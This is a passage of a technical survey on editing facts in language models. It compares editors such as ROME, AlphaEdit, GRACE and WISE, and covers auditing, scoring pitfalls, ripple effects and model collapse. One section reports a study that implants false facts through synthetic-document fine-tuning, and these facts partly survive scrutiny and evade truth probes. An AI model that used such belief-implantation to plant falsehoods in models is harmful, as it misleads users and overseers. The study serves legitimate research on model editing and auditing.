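If overwriting a known entry isn't possible, an editing method can leave the original weights alone and attach each correction as a separate part. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) does this with a codebook attached to one layer. Each entry has a key (the internal state that led to the mistake), a value (a trained replacement for the layer's output) and a radius. When the model runs, GRACE finds the key nearest to the current state. If the state lies within that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise, the model runs as before.

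A single GRACE entry can cover several corrections. When a new mistake falls near an existing key, GRACE widens that key's radius if the two need the same answer; otherwise it shrinks the radius and adds a new entry. After 1,000 ZsRE edits to a small question-answering model, the codebook had 137 keys, or about seven edits per key. Deleting one entry could therefore remove several corrections.

The larger problem is that a GRACE edit rarely applies when the question is reworded. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested GRACE on 1,000 ZsRE questions with Llama 2 7B and measured 93% reliability but only 8% generalisation. An agent would often run into this problem, because a request to draft a letter to Apple is worded very differently from the question "Who is the chief executive of Apple?", even if both depend on the same fact.

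WISE, their own method, copies the second matrix of a feed-forward layer and writes the edits into the copy. For each input, a router measures how differently the copy and the original respond, and uses the copy if the difference exceeds the smallest one that any edited question produced. On the same test, WISE reached 77% reliability and 72% generalisation, and left the unrelated answers unchanged. It trains groups of edits in randomly chosen, partly overlapping portions of the copy and then merges them, so an operator can switch off the whole copy but has no separate part to remove for the Apple edit.

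Adapters offer finer control. The common type, LoRA, adds the product of two small matrices to a frozen weight matrix. *MELO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) stores many LoRA blocks and uses an index in a vector database to decide which to activate. It groups similar edits into clusters. Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, found that the clusters' centres drift as edits arrive, so the index more often activates the wrong block. Their method, SoLA, gives each edit its own adapter and key and freezes both after training. To revoke an edit, the operator deletes its key.

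ALOE, an editor from September 2026, brings the trigger inside the layer. Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, point out that low-rank edits like ROME's already have an implicit address, the row in $\Delta W$ that determines how strongly each key receives the correction. But the editor never trains this row to tell a rewording from a different question. ALOE replaces the fixed change with

$$F(k) = Wk + U\,g(k)$$

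where $W$ is the frozen original matrix, each column of $U$ is the correction for one edit, and $g(k)$ is a list of gates, one per edit. Each gate compares the direction of the current key with a learned address. The gate is exactly zero if the match is too weak and approaches one as the match improves. ALOE learns the addresses from rewordings that should open the gate, unrelated prompts that shouldn't, and questions about the same subject with a different relation. So ALOE trains the Apple edit to stay closed for a question about Apple's headquarters, a restriction that ROME's formula lacks.

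In the toy example, an address of $(1, 0)$ with a threshold above 0.8 would completely stop the spillover to the similar company. But if $(0.8, 0.6)$ were instead the key for an unusual rewording of the Apple question, the same threshold would make the edit miss it. ALOE's results show this problem. Across three models with 839 to 1,301 edits each, 95.5% to 99.9% of the edited questions got the new answer and at least 98.1% of out-of-scope answers stayed the same, but generalisation was only 22% to 47%. In one model examined more closely, the matching gate averaged 0.86 for the original questions and 0.057 for rewordings.

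The explicit trigger helps an audit because it supplies a read event, which ordinary weights lack. With GRACE, SoLA or ALOE, an operator could log which entry, adapter or gate was active when the agent wrote a letter. An auditor could also confirm that the original weights still match the published model. But an active gate shows only that the correction entered the computation, and the model can still produce the wrong name. ALOE also fits all its corrections together to account for overlapping gates, so removing one correction might affect others.

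### What the auditor receives

Four things are worth recording after a ROME edit of the Apple fact: the request, the layer, $\Delta W$, and the exact identity of the edited model. That identity must include any earlier edits, since they can alter the keys and values from which ROME computes the next change. If the operator also keeps the random texts, the covariance estimate and the search settings, an auditor can rerun the editor and check that it produces the same $\Delta W$, apart from small numerical differences. For AlphaEdit, the operator would also keep the projection matrix and the keys of past edits, and for a learned editor such as MEND, the network that predicted the change. ROME's $\Delta W$ has a recognisable form, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses to help identify the edited layer even without a record.

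For any other company, the auditor can compute its key and multiply it by $\Delta W$ to see how far the edit moves the layer's output. A bank with 5,000 corporate clients could rank them by this shift and test the agent on those with the largest shifts. This would be a better way to choose locality questions than sampling unrelated facts at random.

But later layers may cancel or amplify a shift in one layer's output, and nobody can tell from the numbers which statements about a client will change. The new value, $v_*$, is also hard to interpret. The search accepted it because it produced the requested name, but it may have brought other associations with it. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their understanding of these vectors is incomplete, and that edited models guess plausible new facts with no basis in evidence. After they edited GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine,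 the model wrote that Curie had worked with the surgeon Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. Neither claim was in the request, and neither would have appeared in an edit record listing the triple, the layer and $\Delta W$.

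## Does the model believe the correction and reason from it?

An edit is effective if the agent uses the new fact wherever the fact matters. Most published scores measure only whether the edited model gives the new fact as a short answer to the same question that the operator edited. Current editing methods often score above 90% on this measure. Scores drop when the model has to write the answer without help, choose it over the old answer, stick to it when challenged or work out what follows from it. Researchers often describe these harder conditions as tests of whether a model "believes" the edit. By this they mostly mean that it behaves consistently across situations, which an auditor can test without deciding whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense.

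### How scoring can inflate success

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Many editing papers score answers with teacher forcing, a technique from model training in which the test supplies the correct earlier tokens whatever the model would have written. Suppose an edit is meant to make a model answer "John Ternus" when someone asks who runs Apple, but the model still answers "Tim Cook". Suppose also that "John Ternus" consists of three tokens, "John", "Tern" and "us". The model's first token, "Tim", is wrong. The test then replaces it with "John", and the model may well continue with "Tern". Given "John Tern", it will almost certainly add "us". Two of the three tokens match, so the failed edit scores 67%.

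*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this and other scoring conventions matter. The researchers compiled QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets. They tested edits only on questions the model had answered wrongly, so that every edit was a real correction, and applied each edit separately to the original model. Averaged across three open models and up to six editors, reliability on QAEdit was 95.6% with the usual scoring but 38.9% when the model had to answer as it would in use. The choice of questions accounts for little of the gap, because the same change in scoring lowered the average from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

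To separate the causes, Yang and colleagues varied the conventions on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama 3 8B. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Scoring | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Task instructions come before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| No teacher forcing | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
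| Another model judges the answer, with no credit for partial matches | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| The model decides where its answer ends | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

Teacher forcing raises ROME's score by about 8 points and MEMIT's by about 12. ROME, MEMIT and WISE all lose more in the last row. The usual scoring cuts the model's output to the length of the correct answer, which hides anything the model writes after that. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another answered a question about April Fools' Day with the correct date, 1 April, but then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd".

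Endless repetition is arguably a fault of fluency, not knowledge. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, by Gu, Huang and colleagues, also objects to having a judge read up to 512 tokens of output when most correct answers have fewer than five. The distinction between fluency and knowledge matters less to an agent's operator, since a letter that begins "Dear John Ternus John Ternus" is unusable either way. The effect of task instructions is more worrying, because they usually improve the answers of unedited Llama 3 but lowered the score of every editor tested, and an agent's prompt consists largely of instructions.

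### Choosing between the old answer and the new

Gu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test something free-form answers can't show, namely whether an edited model picks its old answer or the new one when it sees both. They edited 1,000 ZsRE facts into Llama 3 8B Instruct with AlphaEdit and two newer editors, RLEdit and UltraEdit, which compute the weight changes differently. They then asked the model about the edited facts, and in some versions it could also choose "uncertain". Gu and colleagues call it "surface compliance" when the model writes the new answer in response to a direct question but doesn't select it from the list.

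They repeated the test with short passages in the prompt, to imitate an agent that has retrieved a document. Some passages supported the new answer, and others supported the old one. One question was who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene. The unedited model answered "Aubert", and the edit replaced this with the correct name, John Russell Hind. The researchers had the unedited model write the passages for the old answers from memory, and kept a passage only if the model gave the same answer again after reading it. The passage for Aubert describes 14 Irene as a radioactive isotope and includes a reminiscence about studying it at college.

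| | Writes the new answer, with teacher forcing | Writes it without teacher forcing | Chooses it, no passage | Chooses it after a passage for the old answer | Chooses it after a passage for the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 45.7% | 18.1% | 33.7% | 14.0% | 88.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 79.4% | 5.9% | 93.5% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 41.9% | 15.9% | 89.1% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 37.3% | 14.5% | 88.9% |

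Teacher forcing inflates the scores. With it, the unedited model scores 45.7% even though nobody had taught it any of the new answers. Without it, the model gives 18.1% of them.

Surface compliance is clearest with RLEdit. The edited model writes the new answer to 72.5% of the questions but chooses it for only 41.9%, 8 points more than the unedited model. An auditor who looked only at the model's probabilities when it answers directly would conclude that the edit had worked, because the log-probability of the new answer exceeds that of the old one by 8.17 on average. If these are natural logarithms, the new answer is typically about 3,500 times as likely as the old one.

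AlphaEdit does much better, with nearly the same score for choosing the new answer as for writing it. So surface compliance is a much larger problem for some editors than for others. But the two scores can be close even if the model writes the new answer for some facts and chooses it for others.

But a passage supporting the old answer cuts AlphaEdit's score from 79.4% to 5.9%, below the unedited model's 14.0%. A passage supporting an answer that is neither old nor new cuts it to 53.6%. Gu and colleagues conclude that editors mainly weaken the old weights' influence without precisely overwriting them, which makes the model more sensitive to whatever is in the prompt. Deferring to a passage isn't a fault in itself, since an agent must do so to use retrieved documents, and the unedited model does it too. But the letter-writing agent's archive may contain years of correspondence addressed to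 Tim Cook, and if the agent retrieves one of those letters, an edit to the weights offers little protection. The firm would have to correct or date the archive as well, and a test of the edit should include prompts that contain old letters.

### Can a multiple-choice question measure belief?

An edited model might fail a multiple-choice question because the editor never trained it to choose between options. AlphaEdit, like ROME, searches for a value that makes the model continue a sentence with "John Ternus", which doesn't involve selecting the letter B from a list. The prompt also reminds the model of the old answer by displaying it, which a direct question doesn't do. A model that fails might therefore have learned the new fact too narrowly to use it in the new format, rather than having kept its old belief.

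The scores also depend on the wording. Gu and colleagues tested three templates on the unedited model, with the options in both orders. Reversing the order made little difference, but the average share of new answers ranged from about 38% to 51% across versions of the test, compared with 33.7% in the table. UltraEdit and the unedited model differ by less than 4 points, which could easily be an effect of format. According to the paper's text, the model chose the new answer less often after editing with RLEdit or UltraEdit, but in the table both score slightly above the unedited model. The safest reading is that neither editor changed the model's choices much.

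The test resembles tasks that agents do, whether or not it measures belief. An agent that looks up Apple in a contact list may find both Cook and Ternus and have to pick one. If it doesn't pick the new answer, the edit has failed for that task, whatever the cause. The results come from one dataset and from models of up to eight billion parameters, but they were not limited to Llama. On Qwen2.5 7B, AlphaEdit's score fell from 90.6% with teacher forcing to 64.0% without it, and UltraEdit's fell from 74.2% to 23.3%.

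No single question format would settle whether the model believes the correction, which is a reason to use several. *KnowledgeSmith* generates six kinds of question for each fact. They cover recalling the fact directly, reversing it, chaining it with other facts, spotting contradictions, comparing the new answer with alternatives, and checking knowledge that should have stayed the same. For the Apple edit, an auditor could similarly ask the agent to draft a letter, fill in a form, pick a recipient and correct a colleague's draft addressed to Cook.

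### Teaching the fact through documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared weight editing with two other ways to change what a model treats as true. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were conceivable, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022. Others were absurd, such as an inverse cube law of gravity. The three methods were:

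- **Prompting:** Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- **Weight editing:** The researchers split a detailed description of each fact into single claims and wrote them into the model with AlphaEdit.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF):** A language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, from a world in which the fact is true. The researchers then trained an adapter on them, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents.

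Slocum and colleagues measured what they call "belief depth", which covers how far the model applies the fact in related tasks, how well the fact survives scrutiny, and whether the model's internal representation of it resembles that of a true statement. One of the false facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. The researchers tested whether the model applied it by asking for code for a smart oven, questioning the model about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and having it estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. They tested whether the fact survived scrutiny by telling the model that its training had included something false, asking it to find the errors in a text that relied on the fact, and having another model argue against the fact over four turns.

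Weight editing did poorly throughout. It often implanted one aspect of a fact without the rest, and the model didn't use the fact reliably in related tasks. Models given the fact in a prompt used it, but tended to give it up when challenged. Beliefs implanted by SDF carried over to related tasks and mostly survived the challenges, and longer reasoning barely weakened them. The absurd facts were the main exception. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. So even with SDF, whether the model appears to believe a fact can depend on how the question is asked.

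The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal state whether a statement is true. It classified most of the facts implanted by prompting or SDF as true, though the absurd ones again did worst. They then trained a stricter probe on a smaller model to distinguish implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. It detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones implanted by SDF. Slocum and colleagues point out that being able to detect the falsehoods doesn't prove that the model disbelieves them, since the probe may respond to peculiarities of the synthetic documents, which use more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

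This test may be unfair to weight editing, because AlphaEdit replaces one object with another and these facts were narratives of several paragraphs. One claim was that a 2022 amendment on abortion in Kansas passed by 52% to 48%. If the edit says only "the amendment", the model can't connect it with the other claims. If it spells out the year, state and subject, the extra words blur the internal representation that AlphaEdit uses as the key. Writing many more versions of each claim didn't consistently help. The Apple correction is much closer to what AlphaEdit was built for, because it is true, plausible and can be written as one triple. The poor results therefore apply most directly to the many corrections in an agent's memory that need explaining, such as a changed screening policy or a new account of why a project failed.

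SDF edits more deeply, but its edits are harder to audit. An approver can read a single triple in a second, whereas an SDF edit requires a set of 40,000 invented documents, any of which might teach the model something else. For the Apple correction, these could include made-up quotations from Ternus or an imaginary reorganisation of the company. Money is a smaller obstacle. Each set contains about 20 million tokens and cost the researchers about $80 per fact to generate with one model, or $16 with a cheaper one. SDF also made the fact too prominent at first, so the model brought it up in answers to distantly related questions. Mixing in web documents and marking the synthetic ones with a special prefix greatly reduced this but didn't eliminate it.

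### Does the model draw the consequences?

The Apple edit should change more than the answer to one question. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the term "ripple effects" for the further updates that an edit implies, and the RippleEdits benchmark. Like the portability tests of Yao and colleagues, the benchmark includes aliases and questions that need an extra step of inference. It also tests whether the model preserves facts that should stay the same, such as the existing members of Apple's board after an edit adds a new one.

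The editing methods tested in 2023 often failed to make these updates, and putting the new fact in the prompt gave the best results. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) reports that direct edits typically reached over 90% accuracy, while success on the ripple effects rarely exceeded 50%, even for the simplest task in RippleEdits.

The 2024 paper also offers an explanation, which fits the way ROME works. Its measure, GradSim, compares how two pieces of knowledge depend on the model's parameters. When the dependence is similar, an edit to one tends to affect the other, even if the two are logically unrelated or contradict each other. ROME's edits also spill over to subjects with similar keys, so an edit to Apple's chief executive can change the model's answer about another company whose chief executive hasn't changed. Similarity inside the model sometimes coincides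 with logical consequence, but an editor that relies on similarity will miss some consequences of an edit and make unwanted changes.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (June 2026) measured both errors by dividing the facts around each edit into those that should change and those that should stay. On RippleEdits, a group of typical editors gave the right new answer for about 63% of the facts that should have changed, but also disrupted about 65% of the facts that should have stayed. An auditor who tested only the desired changes would miss this damage. KnowledgeSmith, which applied AlphaEdit to 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters, similarly found that edits can spread too far, especially when they concern broad concepts. It also found that as the amount of editing data grows, local updates can come to contradict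 the model's other knowledge.

MQuAKE, another benchmark from 2023, consists of questions that take two, three or four steps to answer. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), edited models do worse as the number of steps increases. This is partly because each step adds another chance of error. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time and the steps are independent, it will answer about 64% of two-step questions correctly but only 41% of four-step ones. Conflicts between the new fact and the model's existing knowledge can lower accuracy further.

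*EchoEdit* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two weight editors on a set of invented facts from MQuAKE. Llama 3.1 8B answered 7.1% of the multi-step questions correctly after editing with MEMIT and 7.4% after editing with AlphaEdit. The scores were higher on a set of real changes over time, at 45.3% and 43.6%, perhaps because the newer model had already learned some of those changes. On the part of RippleEdits about well-known facts, the scores were 8.0% and 8.2%. These numbers can't be compared directly with the 63% from June 2026, because the papers use different measures. A claim that an editor "scored well on RippleEdits" is unclear unless it specifies the questions and the measure.

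EchoEdit itself scored 68.6% on the invented facts, 89.4% on the real changes and 53.1% on the well-known facts in RippleEdits. It doesn't change any weights. For each edit, it takes the surrounding facts from an external knowledge graph and asks the model for related entities to add. A language model then writes a rule for updating this graph and removing what is irrelevant. A separate planner breaks each question into steps. EchoEdit answers each step once from the graph and once with the edited fact in the prompt, and another component chooses between the answers if they disagree.

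Suppose one edit changes the musician Benny Bailey's genre to doo-wop and another moves the capital of the United States to Harrisville. Asked for the capital of the country where Bailey's genre originated, EchoEdit looks up the genre, then the country, then the capital. When Shi and colleagues removed the graph, EchoEdit's score on the invented facts fell from 68.6% to 32.8%, so much of its success depends on facts stored outside the model. But storing facts there isn't enough. MeLLo, an older method that also leaves the weights alone, scored 11.6% with Llama and only 1.9% with Qwen2.5 7B, which was lower than either weight editor's score.

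*Beyond Memorization* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an edited model can apply a corrected medical fact to a new case. Its benchmark uses only professional medical exam questions that the model had answered wrongly. It pairs each edited fact with a question that applies the fact to a new clinical scenario, and that the unedited model also got wrong. Most editors corrected fewer than half of the original answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit corrected 47.8% on one exam set and 43.9% on the other, and answered 32.6% and 31.2% of the new scenarios correctly. ROME corrected 37.0% and 32.7% of the original answers. Some combinations of editor and model did better, such as AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5 7B, which corrected 60.0% on the first set.

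Small differences between these scores mean little. On the first exam set, all the scores for Llama 3.1 8B are consistent with a test of only 46 questions. If so, a gap of 4 points is two answers. Questions in the second set have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Some of the lower scores aren't far above that, and part of them could come from edits that only made the model less likely to repeat a wrong answer.

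Chen and colleagues attribute the weak results to editing in only the answer. In their method, the model first uses a reference text to write an explanation of the correct answer, and the editor then writes that explanation into the weights. This improved performance by an average of 7.7% on Llama 3.1 8B and 11.3% on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The method also makes an edit request harder to approve, because someone has to check reasoning written by the model that is about to be edited. The researchers had an AI judge and human reviewers check a sample of the explanations. A hospital that used the method for real corrections would probably want a clinician to read every explanation, and would need to keep each one in the edit record.

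### Which consequences should follow?

All these benchmarks assume that someone knows which facts should change after an edit. Sometimes this is easy, since anyone who accepts that Ternus runs Apple should also accept that he runs the maker of the iPhone. It is less clear in EchoEdit's worked example, which corrects a graph that wrongly gives Kenya as Barack Obama's birthplace. The generated rule also changes Obama's nationality and citizenship. The result is right for Obama, but the rule relies on a judgement about how these facts are related, because birthplace doesn't settle citizenship in general.

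*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is an old philosophical problem. Belief revision is the study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new, and philosophers have no single accepted theory of which old beliefs to give up. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. The edit doesn't determine which, so there is no agreed probability that the model should now assign to "Obama is American". Ordinary edits can raise the same difficulty. Learning that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't determine where the prime minister lives now.

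KnowledgeSmith gives the example of an edit that makes Lyon the capital of France. After the edit, either the Eiffel Tower is no longer in the French capital or it is in Lyon. Most people would assume the tower is still in Paris because they know that governments can move a capital more easily than a tower, but the edit doesn't include that knowledge.

Hase and colleagues list twelve open problems. Several arise because an edit usually consists of only a prompt and a desired output, with no source, evidence or conversation around it. Someone who learns of a new chief executive from Apple's own announcement should revise more beliefs than someone who hears it from a stranger, but the editor gets the same input in both cases. Other problems concern the model, which may behave less like a single agent with one set of beliefs than like a simulator of the many authors in its training data. If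 so, it is unclear whose beliefs an edit changes, which might help explain why an edit can work in a quiz question but fail in a business letter.

To get a case with a definite right answer, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world. They generated a 204-million-token corpus of simple statements based on Wikidata, with some facts depending on others by design. A person's occupation, for example, depended on where the person had studied. They trained a small language model with 83 million parameters on this corpus and calculated what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would conclude from the same data. In simplified form, the reasoner's belief about the occupation of a person $s$ is

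$$p(\text{job} \mid s) = \sum_{\text{school}} p(\text{job} \mid \text{school})\; p(\text{school} \mid s)$$

Suppose 70% of the people from school A are politicians, compared with 10% of those from school B. If a language model is 95% sure that someone went to B and puts the other 5% on A, it should put the chance that this person is a politician at 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.7, or 13%. If an edit makes it 95% sure of A and 5% sure of B, that chance should rise to 67%. A model that accepts the new school but doesn't update its estimate of the person's occupation has not reasoned from the edit.

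Hase and colleagues edited the model by fine-tuning it with a rank-one adapter, a method they describe as competitive with ROME. When an edit should have changed a dependent fact, the model always gave the new answer to the edited question, but its answers about the dependent facts agreed with the Bayesian reasoner only 1% of the time, down from 97% before the edits. The model also failed on simple logic. After learning that someone had attended a particular university, it didn't reliably assign a high probability to the same sentence followed by "is true". Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better, since theirs never seemed to learn what words such as "and", "or" and "not" mean.

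The striking 1% result depends on the rules of the artificial world, where the corpus generator drew each person's occupation based only on their school, so a new school was a reason to expect a new occupation. In the real world, reports that someone worked as a film producer are direct evidence of their occupation. Learning that they attended a different university would hardly weaken that evidence, so a model that kept "producer" would be reasoning well. The researchers could define the right answer only because they had decided in advance which facts depend on which.

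Nobody has made that decision for the Apple edit. The triple doesn't settle whether Tim Cook still works at Apple, and the editor never receives the announcement that does. Before making the edit, the firm could list which further answers should change, which should stay the same and which the edit leaves open, and an auditor could then test the model against that list. The entry for the maker of the iPhone is easy to fill in, and so is the one for Cook's new job if the list's author has read the announcement. But when asked who will open Apple's next product launch, one careful author might write "Ternus" and another might leave the answer open.

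## Does an edit last, and does it leave the rest of the model alone?

A list of answers that should stay the same can't cover everything a model does, and in rare cases a single edit damages almost all of it. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to teach GPT-J that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. The edited model could no longer write coherent text, and it scored close to random guessing on three standard benchmarks.

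### Edits that break a model at once

Running benchmarks after every edit would take too long, so Yang and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, as a quicker warning sign. The unedited models scored between 37 and 68, and anything above 1,000 counted as collapse. Each edit was applied to a fresh copy of the model. With ROME, 85 CounterFact edits caused collapse in GPT-J, 77 in GPT-2 XL and 21 in Llama 2 7B. Even the 85 for GPT-J are only about 0.4% of the edits in CounterFact.

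In most of the edits that broke GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, the subject was a single common word at the start of the sentence. In those that broke Llama 2, the subject was usually a name ending in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr." "Apple" is a single common word, so the firm might be safer wording its request as "The chief executive of Apple is" than as "Apple is led by".

A locality score can miss this kind of damage because locality tests sample a few short answers, which a broken model can still get right. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. The edit got a perfect locality score, but it raised perplexity to 6,275 and cut the model's score on a test of physical common sense to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Another edit, which changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto, got a locality score of zero but left the model working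 normally.

Two checks that take little compute would help catch a collapse. Yang and colleagues found that the weights of a collapsed Llama 2 had changed far more than those of a healthy edited one, so an operator with $\Delta W$ on file can look for an unusually large change before deployment. The operator can also measure perplexity, which closely tracked benchmark scores and needed only 50 sentences in the search for collapses. But perplexity detects drastic damage and won't reveal a handful of wrong facts.

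Yang and colleagues also applied edits one after another. Llama 2 7B had almost the same perplexity and benchmark scores after 107 ordinary CounterFact edits with ROME, but it was useless after 107 edits chosen because they had broken at least one model. The ordinary edits did more damage with MEMIT, lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test from 37% to 28%.

### Why might small changes do broad damage?

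Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why edits that look small can disturb so much else. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B outputs a vector of 4,096 numbers. Across many texts, these vectors vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others.

To measure this, Ren and colleagues ran 100,000 texts through the model and collected the outputs at one layer. A standard decomposition then gave a set of directions, each with a singular value $\sigma_k$ that reflects how much the outputs vary along it. With $n$ texts, the typical size of the signal along direction $k$ is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. An edit shifts the layer's output, and $c_k$ is the part of that shift that lies along direction $k$. Dividing the shift by the typical signal gives the relative change:

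$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

In layer 20, the typical signal is about 1.7 along the strongest direction and about 0.00000002 along the weakest. A shift of 0.01 is less than 1% of the strongest signal but about 440,000 times the weakest. Ren and colleagues argue that such distortions can pass through later layers and affect unrelated answers. If every edit shifted the signal in the same direction, the distortion would grow in proportion to the number of edits.

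The argument assumes that the outputs have directions with very little signal, that each edit is small enough for a linear approximation, and that the directions don't change. The last assumption fails fairly soon with ROME. After 20 ROME edits, the ten strongest directions in layer 30 scored only 0.27 for alignment with their originals, where 1 is perfect alignment. After more than 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, they still scored 0.96. The researchers say the real damage may therefore be worse than the formula predicts, and they present the theory as a falsifiable hypothesis.

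They then checked whether larger values of $R_k$ coincide with worse performance as edits accumulate. The rank correlations with reliability and locality were −0.96 and −0.73 for MEMIT, and −0.86 and −0.91 for ROME. They were weak for AlphaEdit (−0.20 and 0.03), perhaps because it restricts the directions in which the weights can change. Even the strong correlations are limited evidence, because the p-values imply only nine measurements per editor, and anything else that builds up with each edit would also correlate with falling scores.

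Some of the measurements also look odd. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average shift after one edit is identical to two decimals for AlphaEdit, MEMIT and ROME in five of the layers listed. These editors compute different weight changes, so something other than the edits may have contributed to the shifts. In a related reasoning model, a single AlphaEdit edit pushed $R_k$ above 1 in 4,095 of 4,096 directions in most of the layers listed, but the model's mathematics scores barely moved after 100 edits. So a large $R_k$ doesn't by itself mean that a model is damaged. The theory gives a plausible reason to expect side effects, but an auditor couldn't use $R_k$ in place of testing the model.

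### More than a thousand edits in a row

The experiments in the same paper are more useful to an auditor. Ren and colleagues edited the facts in ZsRE one after another, and let the model write its own answers without teacher forcing. Another language model judged whether each answer matched the reference, and agreed with human annotators in 96% of 250 sampled cases. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B after all the edits, which numbered more than 1,000:

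| | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.7% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| ROME | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 2.8% | 2.5% | 10.3% | 2.4% |
| GRACE | 60.3% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 3.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| SCR | 84.4% | 75.6% | 16.0% | 46.4% |

Selective contextual reasoning (SCR), which He, Song and Sun (2025) introduced in *Knowledge Updating?* as an alternative to editing, stores each new fact as text and leaves the weights unchanged. It retrieves the entries closest to a question and has the model judge whether they are relevant. Relevant entries go into the prompt; if there are none, the model answers unaided. He, Song and Sun also co-wrote the paper by Ren and colleagues, so the method that wins the comparison is their own. The test also suits SCR because many of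 the questions closely resemble the stored facts, whereas a request to draft a letter may not resemble the stored note about Apple's chief executive.

AlphaEdit scored 8.4% on locality, compared with 14.3% for the unedited model. Both scores are low because the judge evidently compared the answers with the dataset's reference answers, not with the unedited model's own, and Llama 3.1 8B answered most of the questions incorrectly even before editing. By this measure, AlphaEdit lost about 40% of the unrelated answers that the model originally got right.

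The side effects look larger under a stricter check that compares the output with the unedited model's own words. After sequential editing with AlphaEdit, only 1.3% of the unrelated answers and 10.7% of individual tokens matched exactly. This check counts harmless changes of wording as failures, and even SCR matched exactly in only 46% of cases. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) also measures locality against the unedited model. AlphaEdit kept 38% of the unrelated answers on ZsRE, 53% on CounterFact and 29% on a test of ripple effects. The paper's method, LightEdit, kept at least 97% on all three. It retrieves stored facts and makes the old answer less likely without changing the weights.

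These results differ on how much AlphaEdit changes, but it changes a good deal in all of them, so its Wikipedia sample evidently leaves many facts unprotected.

Editing can preserve a model's general skills even when it changes facts that nobody meant to change. Ren and colleagues edited a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems, including competition problems. Its average score was 53.5% before editing and 53.1% after 100 edits with AlphaEdit. With ROME, the average fell to 50.7% after ten edits and to zero after 100. A firm that used AlphaEdit and checked only general benchmarks would conclude that the Apple edit had changed nothing else, when it might have changed the model's answers about other companies' chief executives.

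### How long do the edits hold?

Whether an edit lasts depends heavily on how many others follow it. Ren and colleagues measured reliability on Llama 3.1 8B at several points in the sequence:

| Edits so far | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 80% | 73% | 43% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 79% | 74% | 73% | 75% | 73% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
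| AlphaEdit | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% | 84% | 80% | 74% | 69% |

MEMIT's pattern is the most dangerous for an operator because reliability barely falls before it collapses. A firm that tested its model after 500 edits would see about the same reliability as after ten, but the edits could still fail completely before edit 1,000. In another of the paper's tests, MEMIT had already failed by edit 500, so the breaking point isn't predictable. ROME failed by edit 50, whereas Llama 2 7B withstood 107 ordinary edits in a 2024 study. However, the two studies used different models and facts, and the earlier one measured general performance rather than whether the edits held.

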